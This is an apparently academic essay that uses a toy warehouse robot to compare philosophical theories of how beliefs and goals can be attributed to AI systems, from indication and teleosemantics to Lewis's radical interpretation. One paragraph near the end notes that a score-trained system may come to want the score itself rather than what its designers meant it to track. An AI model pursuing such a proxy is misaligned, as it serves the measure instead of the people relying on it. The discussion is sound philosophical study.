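content of *s* = the set of world-states that occur in some situation where C holds and the system is in *s*.

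Suppose C requires a clean lens and good light, and under those conditions *u* is on exactly when the package is in A. The content of *u* being on is then {AA, AB}. If dirt on the lens turns *u* on while the package is in B, the content stays the same and the robot is mistaken. A definition that counted every situation could not allow for this mistake.

The difficulty is specifying C. Stanley cites two tests the philosopher Barry Loewer set in 1987 for theories of this type. First, the beliefs the theory attributes must agree, in a lawlike way, with the ones we ordinarily attribute. Second, the theorist must be able to specify the states, the conditions and the notion of information without mentioning meanings or other beliefs.

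### Machines that know without sentences

AI researchers reached a similar definition in the 1980s. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted two ways of attributing knowledge to a machine. On the first, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes sentences that state or imply that fact, in a formal language that someone has interpreted. On the second, the *situated-automata* approach, knowledge is a relation between the machine's states and those of its environment, and only the analyst needs the sentences.

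Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defined knowledge by this correlation and pointed out that knowledge so defined obeys the standard logic of knowledge even if the machine stores no formulas. They used the idea to design agents. According to *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a short summary of their method, the designer describes the agent in a logic of knowledge and then compiles the description into a machine that contains no symbolic expressions. A single unit such as *u* could be part of such a machine.

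Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, gave the definition a general form. A *run* is a complete description of one way the system could develop over time, and a system is a set of runs. At each moment of a run there is a *global state* ⟨*e*, *l*₁, …, *l*ₙ⟩, where *e* is the state of the environment and each *l* is the *local state* of one component. Then:

component *i* knows that φ at time *m* in run *r* if and only if φ is true at every time *m*′ in every run *r*′ where *i* has the same local state as it has at *m* in *r*.

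If the robot has a perfect camera and hasn't yet moved, there are four global states: ⟨AA, on⟩, ⟨AB, on⟩, ⟨BA, off⟩ and ⟨BB, off⟩. When *u* is on, the robot knows that the package is in A. This standard for knowledge is as strict as Dretske's. If we add one run in which a reflection turns *u* on in BB, the robot no longer knows where the package is when *u* is on, even in runs where the package is in A and the camera works perfectly.

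The choice of runs can also give a component knowledge that its signals don't express. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down. No run contains a message that arrives over a dead line, so when Bob receives the message, he knows that the line is up, even though "Hello" doesn't mean that. Alice can't tell whether her message arrived, so she doesn't know that the line is up.

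Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge *external*. A designer uses it to reason about a system, but the component itself can't use what it knows in this sense to answer questions. They therefore accept logical omniscience, and by their definition the robot at the keypad knows the code before it has factored anything.

### Who supplies the worlds and the sentences

In this framework, the designer supplies the worlds. For Fagin and colleagues, an environment state is a complete description of "nature", or of whatever the designer is interested in. They could have started with *k* basic propositions and treated an environment state as one of the 2*ᵏ* ways of making them true or false. They prefer to start with states because states seem more basic to them, but they say that nothing depends on the choice. Stalnaker and Adams faced the same choice of what to start with.

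Later versions, which draw on a 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Vardi and Yoram Moses, also make the interpretation of the sentences explicit. In *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, an *interpreted system* is a pair (R, π), where R is a set of runs and π assigns a truth-value to each basic proposition at each time in each run. Somebody has to write π, and if the engineer swapped the two rooms in it, the sentence "The robot knows that the package is in A" would become true when *u* is off.

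This exchange changes only the engineer's notation, because π interprets her sentences, not the robot's states. The robot's local state still excludes the same global states.

She also has to choose the local states. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) notes that the details depend on the application, but suggests as a rule of thumb that a local state should contain the local information an agent may use in deciding what to do. Suppose the robot saves every camera image to a log that none of its programs can read. If the log were part of the local state, the robot would know a great deal that could never affect its wheels. The rule excludes the log, and the engineer can apply it by tracing the robot's wiring, without first working out what any of the robot's states mean.

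### A decoy in room A

Now suppose the warehouse also contains a decoy, an empty box that looks just like the package on camera, and the 1,000 cases are as follows.

| Situation | Cases | *u* on |
|---|---|---|
| The package is in A | 500 | 450 |
| The package is in B and the decoy is in A | 100 | 90 |
| Neither is in A | 400 | 20 |

When *u* is on, the package is in A in 450 of 560 cases, or about 80 per cent. Either the package or the decoy is in A in 540 of them, or about 96 per cent. If a state is about whatever it correlates with best, then *u* is about the package *or the decoy*, and the robot makes no mistake when it sees the decoy and sets off for room A.

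Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Anything that turns a state on can be added to its content with "or", and the more causes we add, the less the state can be wrong. This isn't a problem for defining knowledge, since nobody can know what is false, but it is a problem for defining belief, because a belief must be able to be false.

The original list of four world-states leaves out the decoy, so the engineer would find only that *u* sometimes comes on in BA and BB, and would conclude that *u* indicates nothing about the rooms. She needs a longer list that includes the decoy even to state the disjunctive content.

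Jerry Fodor proposed a solution called *asymmetric dependence*. He would argue that decoys turn *u* on only because packages do, and not the other way round. If we changed the robot so that packages no longer turned *u* on, decoys would stop doing so too, but we could teach it to ignore decoys without affecting its response to packages. This seems right for some changes and wrong for others. If we painted all the packages white, they would stop turning *u* on, but the brown decoys would still do so. The engineer has to decide which changes count, and it is tempting to choose the ones that give *u* the content she expected.

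### Stating the normal conditions without mentioning content

Stalnaker's optimal conditions could exclude the decoy if we had a reason to count the decoy's absence as one of them. Some conditions are easy to state in physical terms, such as that the light is bright enough, the lens is clean, and the battery voltage is within range. These pass Loewer's second test, but they all hold when the robot is looking straight at the decoy.

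The engineer could add the condition that there is no empty brown box in room A. This condition is also physical and doesn't mention beliefs or meanings, but she has to justify adding it. Another engineer might exclude full boxes instead and conclude that *u* is about the decoy. If the first engineer replies that a decoy *misleads* the robot, she is relying on the content that the conditions were supposed to determine.

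Researchers who model unreliable computer systems make this choice explicitly. In *The Persistence of False Memory* (2020), each agent has a set of faulty events and counts as correct until one of them happens to it. An agent may also seem to have observed an event that was faked. With a similar list, the engineer could say that when *u* is on, the robot knows that *if it has suffered no fault*, the package is in A. The definition of a fault doesn't mention content, but she still has to write the list. If she leaves the decoy off, this conditional is false in some runs, so the robot doesn't know that the conditional is true.

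She might define normal conditions as the usual ones, since the decoy is alone in A in only a tenth of the cases. But the conditions that determine what a state is about can be rare. Burnt toast might cause nine out of ten of a kitchen smoke alarm's alerts, and the alerts could still be about fires.

It is even harder to fix the content of states that depend on inference. Suppose the robot turns *u* on after reading a delivery schedule instead of looking through its camera. It will be right about the package only if the schedule is *correct* and the robot has *understood* it. Those are facts about content, and facts about light or voltage can't replace them. The engineer might first determine the content of the robot's record of the schedule by that record's own normal conditions, then use that content to state the conditions for *u*. This avoids circularity as long as the explanation ends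 in states that don't depend on others. It fails if the robot also uses *u* to decide whether to trust the schedule.

### Training as selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but biologists count only the pumping as its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, *teleosemantics* makes the content of a representation depend on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Its defenders generally take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection or another natural process. Ruth Millikan developed one such theory in the 1980s, and Nicholas Shea has developed another more recently.

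For the robot, training can take the place of natural selection. Suppose its makers began with random connections and put a weighing plate at the delivery point. Each time the robot set the package down there, the training program strengthened the connections that had led it to do so. The links from the camera to *u* and from *u* to the wheels survived because *u* was often on when the package was in A, and the robot then went to A and collected it.

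On this account, the normal conditions are the ones in which *u* contributed to the deliveries that shaped it. The engineer can look for them in the training logs without knowing what *u* means. If there were no decoys during training, decoys don't help explain why *u* has its connections, so she has a reason to call the robot's response to a decoy an error, even if such errors later outnumber the successes.

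Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, warn against applying evolutionary explanations directly to machines. They imagine Jones, who sees the thing in front of him as a snake, not merely as a thin band of black, red and yellow. One explanation is that recognising snakes helped his ancestors survive. AI systems have no such ancestors. Cappelen and Dever therefore want to remove the specifically human parts of such theories and keep the more general idea of *externalism*, that content depends partly on facts outside the thing that has it.

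Cappelen and Dever compare content to the value of a banknote. Examining the note's molecules and threads won't reveal what makes it valuable, because its value depends on what people do with it. They think researchers make the same mistake when they search a network for whatever gives its outputs meaning. This is persuasive for *u*, since even a complete wiring diagram wouldn't show which room the camera was pointing at. But the engineer still needs the diagram to find out which unit the training shaped and how it affects the wheels, and Cappelen and Dever accept that a system's internal state may help determine content.

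Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that scores loan applicants. Training brought its scores closer to those human assessors had given in old cases. With other data, the same initial network might have become a program for judging people's politics. The assessors' scores already meant something, so an account that relies on them can explain how SmartCredit's output inherited its meaning, but not how anything came to have meaning in the first place. An account of the robot's weighing plate doesn't have this limitation, because the plate responds to weight whatever its makers were thinking when they installed it.

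### What did training select *u* for?

If every package in training was a brown box and there were no other brown boxes, then *u* being on correlates equally in the logs with a package being in A and with a brown box being in A. Turning on for a decoy would be a mistake if *u*'s function is to detect packages, but not if its function is to detect brown boxes. The engineer might reply that a decoy would have earned no reward, because it was too light for the plate. That favours packages over brown boxes, but it also favours *heavy* brown boxes, since a box of bricks would have earned the reward. Training selects between two contents only if it includes a case that fits one but not the other, or at least would have responded differently to such a case.

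A related problem is how far along the causal chain a state's content lies. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, imagines a planet where every black object has a red object sealed inside it and every white object has a green one. A fast chemical process links each outer colour to the inner one. When a creature called Karl looks at a black object, his brain state could have the function of tracking the black surface or the red interior. One could define a relation, "tracking₁₇", that Karl has only to the black, and another, "tracking₁₈", that he has only to the red. But Pautz sees nothing in the physical facts that makes one of them the relation that matters. The same question arises for *u*, because it depends on a pattern of light at the lens as well as on the package that produces it.

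In another of Pautz's cases, Karl's father comes from a population in which brain state B has the function of tracking blue, and his mother from one in which it has the function of tracking yellow. Karl is born without eyes and one day hallucinates while in state B. His ancestry doesn't settle which colour B represents. An engineer could produce a similar case by combining the networks of two robots, one that had learned to use *u* for room A and one that had learned to use it for room B.

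Pautz is arguing against a theory of conscious experience. He thinks it makes no sense for it to be radically indeterminate which colour Karl experiences, but he leaves open whether thoughts can be indeterminate in this way. So the engineer can accept that the content of *u* is not fully determinate, unless *u* involves an experience. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman recommends that defenders of teleosemantics accept such indeterminacy, and compares it with vagueness.

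Indeterminate content differs from disjunctive content. If *u* meant "the package or the decoy is in A", the robot would be right when the decoy is in A, but if it is indeterminate whether *u* is about packages or brown boxes, it is also indeterminate whether the robot is right. The engineer could record this by writing two sets of world-states next to *u* and claiming only what follows from both. She could still say the robot is mistaken when a reflection turns *u* on and there is no box in A.

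### Identical networks with different histories

Suppose two robots have, by coincidence, ended training with exactly the same weights. One learned by collecting packages and never saw a decoy, and the other learned by collecting decoys and never saw a package. When either robot faces a decoy, *u* comes on. If history determines content, the first robot is wrong and the second is right, though they will behave identically from now on. An engineer doesn't need this difference to predict their movements, only to say which of them has made a mistake.

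The philosophers' version of this case is Swampman, a perfect human being who forms by chance out of matter in a swamp. He has no evolutionary history, so a strictly historical theory implies that his thoughts have no content. The machine equivalent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained network. (An ordinary copy of the weights is less of a problem, because the training explains why the copy is as it is.)

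*Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses a version of the theory on which Swampman has meaningful thoughts, because we can understand them well as optimised to correspond to the world, much as we can explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. On this version, content depends on how a system works now. But nothing has optimised Swampman's thoughts, so the theorist has to say when a system looks optimised for a certain correspondence, and to whom. The comparison with chess doesn't help much, because the desire that explains the moves has content of its own.

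Pautz has a more general objection to theories that rely on connections with the environment. He imagines a brain that forms by accident in empty space and goes through the same states as Karl's. Pautz argues from research on perception that this brain would have the same experiences as Karl and share many of his beliefs, though it has never tracked anything. The objection is strong if internal processing alone determines experience and if experience has content. Someone who only wants to interpret a robot, and doubts that it has experiences, can set the objection aside.

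Another of his cases is closer to *u*. Karl, who has no language, has a detector in his brain that responds when there are exactly 167 things behind him and makes him walk forward. A theory that requires only tracking and some resulting behaviour implies that Karl believes there are exactly 167 things behind him. Pautz finds this plainly false, because Karl has no way of thinking about such numbers. The case suggests that a theory of what people ordinarily call belief needs more than a reliable detector with a history, though the thin sense of belief that applies to thermostats also applies to Karl's detector.

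### Contents that we have no words for

All these theories assume that *u* is about something an engineer can name. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider systems for which this may be false. In their example, people in a community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. It may have found a factor linking them that no expression in our language describes.

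The possible-worlds approach can deal with some such cases, because a set of world-states needs no name. If the system's warning comes on in an odd assortment of world-states, the engineer can list them, but only if the world-states she has to choose from already reflect the distinctions the system makes. Cappelen and Dever also allow for more foreign contents, such as maps whose geometry we couldn't follow or outputs that are only constraints on probabilities. Some of these wouldn't have truth conditions, so no set of world-states would correctly label them.

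They suggest two ways of dealing with such a system. One is *bridging*, or finding a content of our own that is similar to the system's, overlaps with it, or has a similar role. The other is *integration*, or adopting the system's content as ours. We might introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "having the feature that the system detects when its red light flashes". As they point out, this is too easy. It is like writing "whatever *u* is about" beside *u*. We would do better if "gloobish" meant the feature itself, as it might if we deferred to the system as we defer to experts. But to know whether we had succeeded, we would need to know what gives the system's states their content.

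The relation that gives them content might be foreign too. Cappelen and Dever discuss GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its sentences might get their meanings from the conventions of English speakers, or partly from the methods that the Common Crawl archive used to collect its training text. If the conventions are responsible, GPT-3 gets its content from people who already have thoughts and a language. *Three Views of Language & the Mind* (Speaks 2003) defends a similar view of human belief, on which many of our beliefs depend partly on the meanings of words in a public language. Speaks recognises that this threatens to be circular, because something has to give those words their meanings. The threat is smaller for GPT-3, since English words had meanings before anyone trained the model.

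If we allow unfamiliar relations to give states their content, we need a way to reject silly ones. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs and follows no conventions, Alex answers that rocks get their content differently, from the positions of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever reply that if contents are truth conditions, whatever gives a state its content must be able to explain differences in truth conditions. A system's different reactions to different situations can explain them, but the positions of the crystals can't. This gives us a reason to attribute content to *u* rather than to the rock. It doesn't help us choose between packages and brown boxes, because *u*'s reactions could explain either content.

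For systems whose contents are too foreign for that reply, Cappelen and Dever propose to look at what contents are *for*. For instance, people use names to pass on information about distant things, which may be why a name's causal history matters more to its meaning than the descriptions a speaker has in mind. AI systems may not be able to know anything, so Cappelen and Dever suggest considering what people can come to know from a system's outputs. If the warehouse staff watch a light connected to *u* because they want to find packages, that is a reason to say that *u* is about packages. The staff's thoughts about packages already have content, so this helps interpret the robot but doesn't explain content in general. It also gives no answer for a robot that works alone at night, when the engineer has only its circuits, its history and what it does when *u* comes on as evidence.

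## Fixing beliefs and goals together from behaviour

When *u* is on, the robot goes to room A, and when *u* is off, it goes to room B. To get from these movements to what the robot thinks, an engineer can use the principle that an agent does what would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. Stalnaker turned this principle into two definitions in *Inquiry*, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote. In paraphrase:

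- An agent desires that P if it is disposed to do things that would tend to make P true, supposing that its beliefs were true.
- An agent believes that P if it is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing that P and its other beliefs were true.

Each definition mentions the attitude that the other defines, so the engineer has to look for beliefs and desires that satisfy both at once.

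### How many interpretations fit?

On its own, the robot's walk to A fits both a *fetcher*, which believes the package is in A and wants to be with it, and an *avoider*, which believes the package is in B and wants to be away from it. Watching what the robot does when *u* is off narrows the possibilities but does not distinguish between these two.

Suppose the engineer assumes that each setting of *u* goes with a definite belief about the package's room, and that the robot's goal never changes. With two possible beliefs for each setting and sixteen possible goals, she has 64 combinations to check. If the robot believes that the package is in A when *u* is on, it expects going to A to lead to AA and going to B to lead to AB, so its goal must include AA and leave out AB. If it believes that the package is in B when *u* is off, the goal must also include BB and leave out BA. Only {AA, BB} fits,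 which makes the robot a fetcher. If she swaps the two beliefs, only {AB, BA} fits, which makes the robot an avoider. If the robot believes the same thing whether *u* is on or off, no goal fits, because the robot would have to prefer each room to the other.

So two of the 64 combinations remain, and dropping an assumption allows more. If the goal can change, *u* might have nothing to do with beliefs. The robot might want to be in A when *u* is on and in B when *u* is off, wherever the package is. If beliefs come in degrees, a continuum of fetchers is possible, because any credence above 0.5 that the package is in A will send a fetcher there.

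### Defining several states at once

David Lewis had a method for defining terms that depend on each other, which built on work by Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains how it applies to the mind. We write down what common sense tells us about how beliefs, desires, perception and action affect one another. We then replace the names of the mental states with variables, and say that some states are related in this way. For the robot, a very small version might be:

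*There are states x and y such that a package in A usually causes x, and x and y together usually cause the robot to go to A.*

"The belief that the package is in A" then means whatever state is *x*, and "the goal of being with it" means whatever state is *y*. The sentence mentions only a package, a room and some causes, not beliefs or goals, so the two definitions are no longer circular in a harmful way. Lewis called such a definition a "package deal". If no states fit the description exactly, the names refer to the states that fit it best, as long as they fit well enough.

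The method can still allow several solutions, as joint definitions in arithmetic can. If we delete the clause about what causes *x*, the remaining clauses describe only two states that together send the robot to A, and we could just as well call these the avoider's belief and goal. The method's success therefore depends largely on which clauses we include and whether we can state them without mentioning content.

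### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that seems to offer a unique solution. A modeller supplies a list of *states* (ways the world might be) and a list of *consequences* (things that might happen to the agent). An *act* is any assignment of consequences to states. If the agent's preferences among all these acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they rank the acts by expected utility, using exactly one probability function on the states and a utility function on the consequences that is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

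In the robot's case, the two states could be the package being in A or in B, and the two consequences could be the robot being with the package or apart from it. Going to A gives "with" in the first state and "apart" in the second, and going to B gives the reverse. A choice between these acts can't show whether the robot is a fetcher or an avoider. But Savage's list also contains an act that gives "with" in both states. Suppose the warehouse has a green rail that leads to the package wherever it is, and a red rail that leads to the other room. If the robot chooses the green rail, it seems to be a fetcher. In that case, when it goes to A while *u* is on, this shows that it thinks the package is more likely to be there.

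The engineer can even measure the robot's credence that the package is in A. She adds a rail with a dial that sets the chance that the rail leads to the package. If the robot is indifferent between going to A and taking this rail with the dial at 80 per cent, its credence is 0.8.

However, an avoider that thought the green rail led to the empty room would take it too. The engineer has assumed that the robot understands the rails as she does, so her lists of states and consequences already contain some of the content she wanted to discover. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, report that the philosopher Donald Davidson rejected an earlier method of Ramsey's on similar grounds. In that method, the interpreter offers the agent gambles described in sentences, so she must already understand the agent's language.

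The uniqueness of the probabilities also depends on treating each consequence as equally valuable in every state. Suppose being apart from the package is worth 0, being with it is worth 1 in either room, and the robot's credences are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The chance of finding the package in A then contributes 0.8 to an act's value, and the chance of finding it in B contributes 0.2. Now suppose instead that the credences are 2/3 and 1/3, and that being with the package is worth 2 in A and 1 in B. The contributions are 4/3 and 1/3. They are still in a ratio of four to one, so the robot would rank every act as before. (In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the probabilities can vary even without this complication.)

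### Karl as a physical system

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave the interpreter no such help. He asked us to imagine knowing everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he would have moved in other circumstances, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl has the beliefs he has, not how a psychologist could discover them. If the physical facts leave something unsettled, there is no further fact about it, and the same thing would be unsettled for an exact physical copy of Karl.

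Lewis meant behaviour described in purely physical terms. Karl's fingers moving along a certain path is behaviour in this sense, but saying that he is signing a cheque is already an interpretation. Likewise, an engineer can record that the robot's wheels took it to A, but not that it went there to fetch something.

Lewis listed six constraints on an interpretation, and four of them concern language. The remaining two apply to a robot that doesn't speak:

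- *Rationalisation*: the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to spell this out as maximising expected utility.
- *Charity*: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, given his life so far. Roughly, some method of learning from evidence should lead us to our beliefs and Karl to his, and some set of basic values should do the same for our desires and his. The match need only be approximate, since his training may have taught him to like raw eel.

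According to Elliott, many critics take this article to be the whole theory, although Lewis improved on it later. Elliott reconstructs the improved version from a principle of *fit*, which applies to total states of an agent. In a simplified form, we may assign a state *s* the probability function P and utility function U only if, for every possible body of evidence *e*,

- the state that *e* would put the agent in has the functions P(· | *e*) and U, and
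- that state causes the behaviour with the highest expected utility according to those functions.

Here P(· | *e*) is P after the agent has learned *e*. The principle also covers evidence the agent never receives. In Elliott's example, part of Karl's fear of clowns is that he would run away from red noses and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town. An engineer can check such responses more easily than Karl's interpreter can, because she can copy the robot and show each copy something different.

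The principle keeps U fixed while the evidence changes, so it rules out the robot whose goal depends on *u*, but the fetcher and the avoider both still fit. Suppose the robot's camera has just shown it the package in room A.

| | Fetcher | Avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the package is in A, given the image | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Outcome with utility 1 | With the package | Apart from it |
| Expected utility of going to A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
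| Expected utility of going to B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The avoider treats its camera as a reliable guide to where the package isn't. To rule out such interpretations, Lewis added principles of *humanity*, which favour some contents over others. They count against a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, strange ways of learning from evidence, and gerrymandered contents, such as a desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday. The principle against gerrymandered contents relies on a distinction between more and less natural properties. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* notes that Lewis introduced this distinction only in 1983. The avoider's way of learning from the camera counts against it, but its wish to be away from the package needn't be strange, since the package might be a bomb.

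Lewis also corrected how he had stated the problem. In 1974 he had written as if we could interpret Karl on his own, which Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, called "unduly individualistic". According to Elliott, Lewis had thought from the beginning that we must consider what a state typically does in members of Karl's *kind*. Suppose one robot in a fleet left the factory with its wheel cables crossed, so that it goes to B when *u* is on. On its own it looks like an avoider that trusts its camera, but as a member of the fleet it is a fetcher with a fault. Karl's kind is presumably humankind, but a trained network could be grouped with every copy of its weights, every network of the same design, or every system trained for the same job. The theory needs a way to choose among these kinds without appealing to shared beliefs and goals, which would be circular.

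### Evidence, preferences and the size of the package

The principle of fit refers to evidence, which has content of its own, for example that the package is in A. Several critics have objected that Lewis must therefore fix the contents of experience before he can fix beliefs. This would be difficult, because what we expect to see can influence what we see.

Elliott replies that experiences belong in the same joint definition. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for an experience of something round, but only if it also changes beliefs and behaviour in the ways we would expect. Experiences, beliefs and goals all constrain one another, and physical causes and bodily movements anchor the whole network.

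This answers the charge of circularity, but it makes the avoider a possible interpretation again. Suppose we count the camera image that a package in A produces as an experience of a package in B. The avoider then learns sensibly from its camera, and charity gives us no reason to fault its beliefs. Only the clause about what typically causes the image rules this out. So in the robot's case the choice ultimately depends on indication, as it did when the engineer watched what switched *u* on.

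Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also think Lewis's promise of a unique answer comes from Bolker's theorem about preferences. They set two conditions for any account that reduces beliefs and desires to physical facts. It must rule out every scenario in which the physical facts are the same but the attitudes differ, and it must explain every attitude. They argue that an interpreter who relies on existing theorems either can't single out the correct interpretation, can't apply her method to ordinary agents, or needs information she can't get.

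Elliott answers that Lewis never needed such a theorem. Karl's preferences fit a decision theory if some probabilities and utilities would produce them. The theorems need stronger axioms, which common sense gives us no reason to expect Karl to satisfy. Elliott also argues that we can't infer Karl's preferences from the choices he would make if he had different options, because his beliefs might then be different too. For example, an engineer who closes the corridor to A to see whether the robot would rather go to B or stay where it is may also lead it to believe that something is going on in A.

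This seems right about Lewis, but it means that the uniqueness has to come from somewhere else. Elliott concedes that Lewis only sketched the principles of fit and said even less about humanity. Lewis was content with some indeterminacy. In his view, everyday psychology gives little guidance on puzzle cases because most of them never arise. This is less reassuring for artificial systems than for Karl, because puzzle cases may be ordinary for them.

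### Stalnaker on natural properties

Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, accepts that rationality helps to determine what people think, but doubts that natural properties can determine what rationality leaves open. Lewis had developed the appeal to natural properties in reply to an argument of Hilary Putnam's about language. Putnam argued that, if the world contains enough things, we can make any consistent set of sentences true by choosing what the words refer to. Lewis's constraint is that the words must refer to reasonably natural properties, so some consistent theories will be false.

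Putnam's standard answer to such proposals was that the new constraint is only more theory, made of words that we can also reinterpret. Lewis thought this missed the point, because an interpretation has to *conform* to the constraint, whether or not the person we are interpreting states or believes it. Stalnaker finds this wholly persuasive. Anyone who explains how language relates to the world has to use some language, but that doesn't make the explanation circular. Likewise, an engineer's constraints needn't appear anywhere in the robot's memory.

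He objects that the constraint applies to predicates, and behaviour doesn't contain any. He considers a substitute constraint, that a set of worlds can be someone's total belief only if some theory stated in natural terms determines it. But almost any beliefs will rationalise Karl's behaviour if we adjust his desires, and the adjustment doesn't seem to need unnatural beliefs. The fetcher and the avoider support this, because neither room is more natural than the other, and being apart from a package is about as natural as being with it.

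Stalnaker concludes that we need causal constraints on belief. Lewis's description of common sense already suggests some, since it includes the idea that perception keeps giving us mostly true beliefs about our surroundings. Stalnaker thinks Lewis was reluctant to use them because Lewis wanted content to depend only on what is inside the thinker. He adds that Lewis could hardly have had such content anyway, once content depends on what is typical of a thinker's kind. If Elliott is right that causes belong among the principles of fit, he and Stalnaker disagree more about what Lewis was entitled to say than about how to interpret the robot.

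### Williams's appeal to good reasons

The philosopher J. R. G. Williams defends a theory descended from Lewis's, in which the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent respond best to reasons, given its evidence and its dispositions to act. For Williams, responding well to reasons takes more than consistency, because someone can be coherent and still believe things that no sensible person would believe on her evidence. Elliott insists that Lewis asked only for the modest rationality that common sense expects of people.

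This helps exclude *bubble* interpretations, on which an agent has almost no confidence in anything outside its immediate surroundings and doesn't care what happens there. Such an agent may behave just as we do. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) discusses Chalmers's suggestion that perception could exclude these interpretations by giving spatial concepts their ordinary meanings. Williams doubts this, because a perceptual state that has the function of responding when one thing is near another may equally have the function of responding to any relation that coincides with nearness wherever the agent and its ancestors have been. Williams prefers to reject bubble interpretations on the grounds that they make the agent unreasonable.

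Williams says something similar about *twisted* interpretations, which change what each concept refers to in ways that cancel out. We could take the robot's symbol for the package to refer to the robot, and its symbol for being in A to mean "is the robot while the package is in A, or is the package while the robot is in A". The robot's record that the package is in A is then true at AA and AB, as before. An engineer can ignore the twist if she only wants to label records with sets of world-states, but not if she wants to know what the symbols refer to. Williams argues that the twisted properties are useless for explaining anything, so an agent who generalised with them would be reasoning badly.

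Another critic, Imogen Dickie, asks what happens if the ordinary properties explain nothing either. In her example, Sally sees that red balls keep turning upwards and concludes that all of them do, but a demon with a tennis racquet is diverting them on a whim. Williams answers that Sally's explanation, though false, is still a good one because it is simple, predicts what she sees and uses properties of the right sort.

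Williams defends this answer with a theory on which a justified belief comes from a properly functioning system that aims at forming true beliefs. But to say whether a system's beliefs are true, we need to know what they are about, which is what the interpretation was supposed to settle. His theory can still work if he defines functions, reasons and contents together, but he can't treat reasons as a starting point that we understand independently.

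Pautz instead objects to theories that tie each belief to a sentence in the head. In his example, Karl, who has no language, is happily eating ice cream when his inner sentences get scrambled for ten seconds. The sentence meaning "this tastes disgusting" is now in the place for beliefs, but his experiences and behaviour stay the same. Pautz thinks it is obvious that Karl still believes the ice cream tastes good. Williams has since dropped the requirement that an agent's beliefs match its inner states one to one. In his revised theory, the possible interpretations depend on how the agent works, so we interpret sentences if it thinks in sentences and maps if it thinks in maps.

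He still holds that the inner workings matter. A creature that looked up every response in an enormous table could behave exactly like Sally and, he says, be "as dumb as a toaster". So an engineer can't apply his theory to a network from its behaviour alone, because she must first find out what format its states have.

### Starting with a few simple desires

*Success semantics* defines a belief by the conditions under which acting on it would succeed. This too seems to require knowing the agent's desires first. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, describes how J. T. Whyte tried to break the circle in 1991. Whyte began with simple desires and defined their contents without mentioning beliefs. On his account, such a desire is for whatever makes it go away in a way that strengthens the behaviour that produced that result.

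Suppose the robot has a pressure pad in its gripper and a unit, *w*, that drives it to keep moving. When something heavy presses on the pad, *w* switches off, and the robot becomes more likely to repeat what it has just done. Cutting the power would also switch *w* off, but it wouldn't make the robot more likely to repeat anything, so *w* isn't a desire for a power cut. If *w* and *u* together send the robot to A, and going there would switch *w* off in the way that reinforces behaviour only if something heavy is in A, then *u* is the belief that something heavy is in A. On this account, the robot can't be an avoider. The engineer can work out what the robot wants from pressure and reinforcement, and then use that to work out what it believes.

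A desire can go away in the right manner without the agent getting what it wanted, which is a problem for Whyte's definition. Fake chocolate with the right taste and crunch would end a craving for chocolate and reinforce the behaviour that led to eating it, so the definition counts the fake as part of what the person wanted. A box of bricks has the same effect on the robot, so the definition counts the box as part of what the robot wanted too.

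Shojaeenejad therefore starts with what he calls *immediate desires*, such as a desire for a chocolate-like taste, which fake chocolate does satisfy. He uses these to define a first set of beliefs, uses those beliefs to define less immediate desires, and repeats the process. This avoids circularity because each level depends only on levels already defined. He also replaces the claim that true beliefs guarantee success with the weaker claim that they make it more likely. This is sensible, because a robot with true beliefs about the package may still be stopped by a locked door.

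For the robot, the equivalent of a taste is a reading on its pressure pad. Whether a desire for such a reading can lead to a goal about *packages* depends on whether the robot ever treats a reading as a means to something further, or as a sign that could mislead it. If it never does either, we have no reason to think it wants anything beyond the reading. The same question arises for a system that has learned to pursue a high score. Its designers may have meant the score to track something in the world, but under the definition the system desires the score itself until its behaviour shows otherwise.

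### Telling odd goals from bad planning

So far the engineer has assumed that the robot pursues its goals fairly well. If she can't assume this, she might look for the simplest account of both what it wants and how badly it pursues it. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations aren't enough to separate an agent's preferences from its irrationality. They divided an agent into a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and may be irrational in any way.

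Different pairs can produce the same behaviour. Even if the engineer already knows that *u* tells the robot where the package is, the rule "go to A when *u* is on and to B when it is off" fits all of these:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the room with the higher expected reward | 1 for being with the package |
| Chooses the room with the lower expected reward | 1 for being apart from it |
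| Follows the rule, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Chooses the action with the higher reward | 1 for following the rule |

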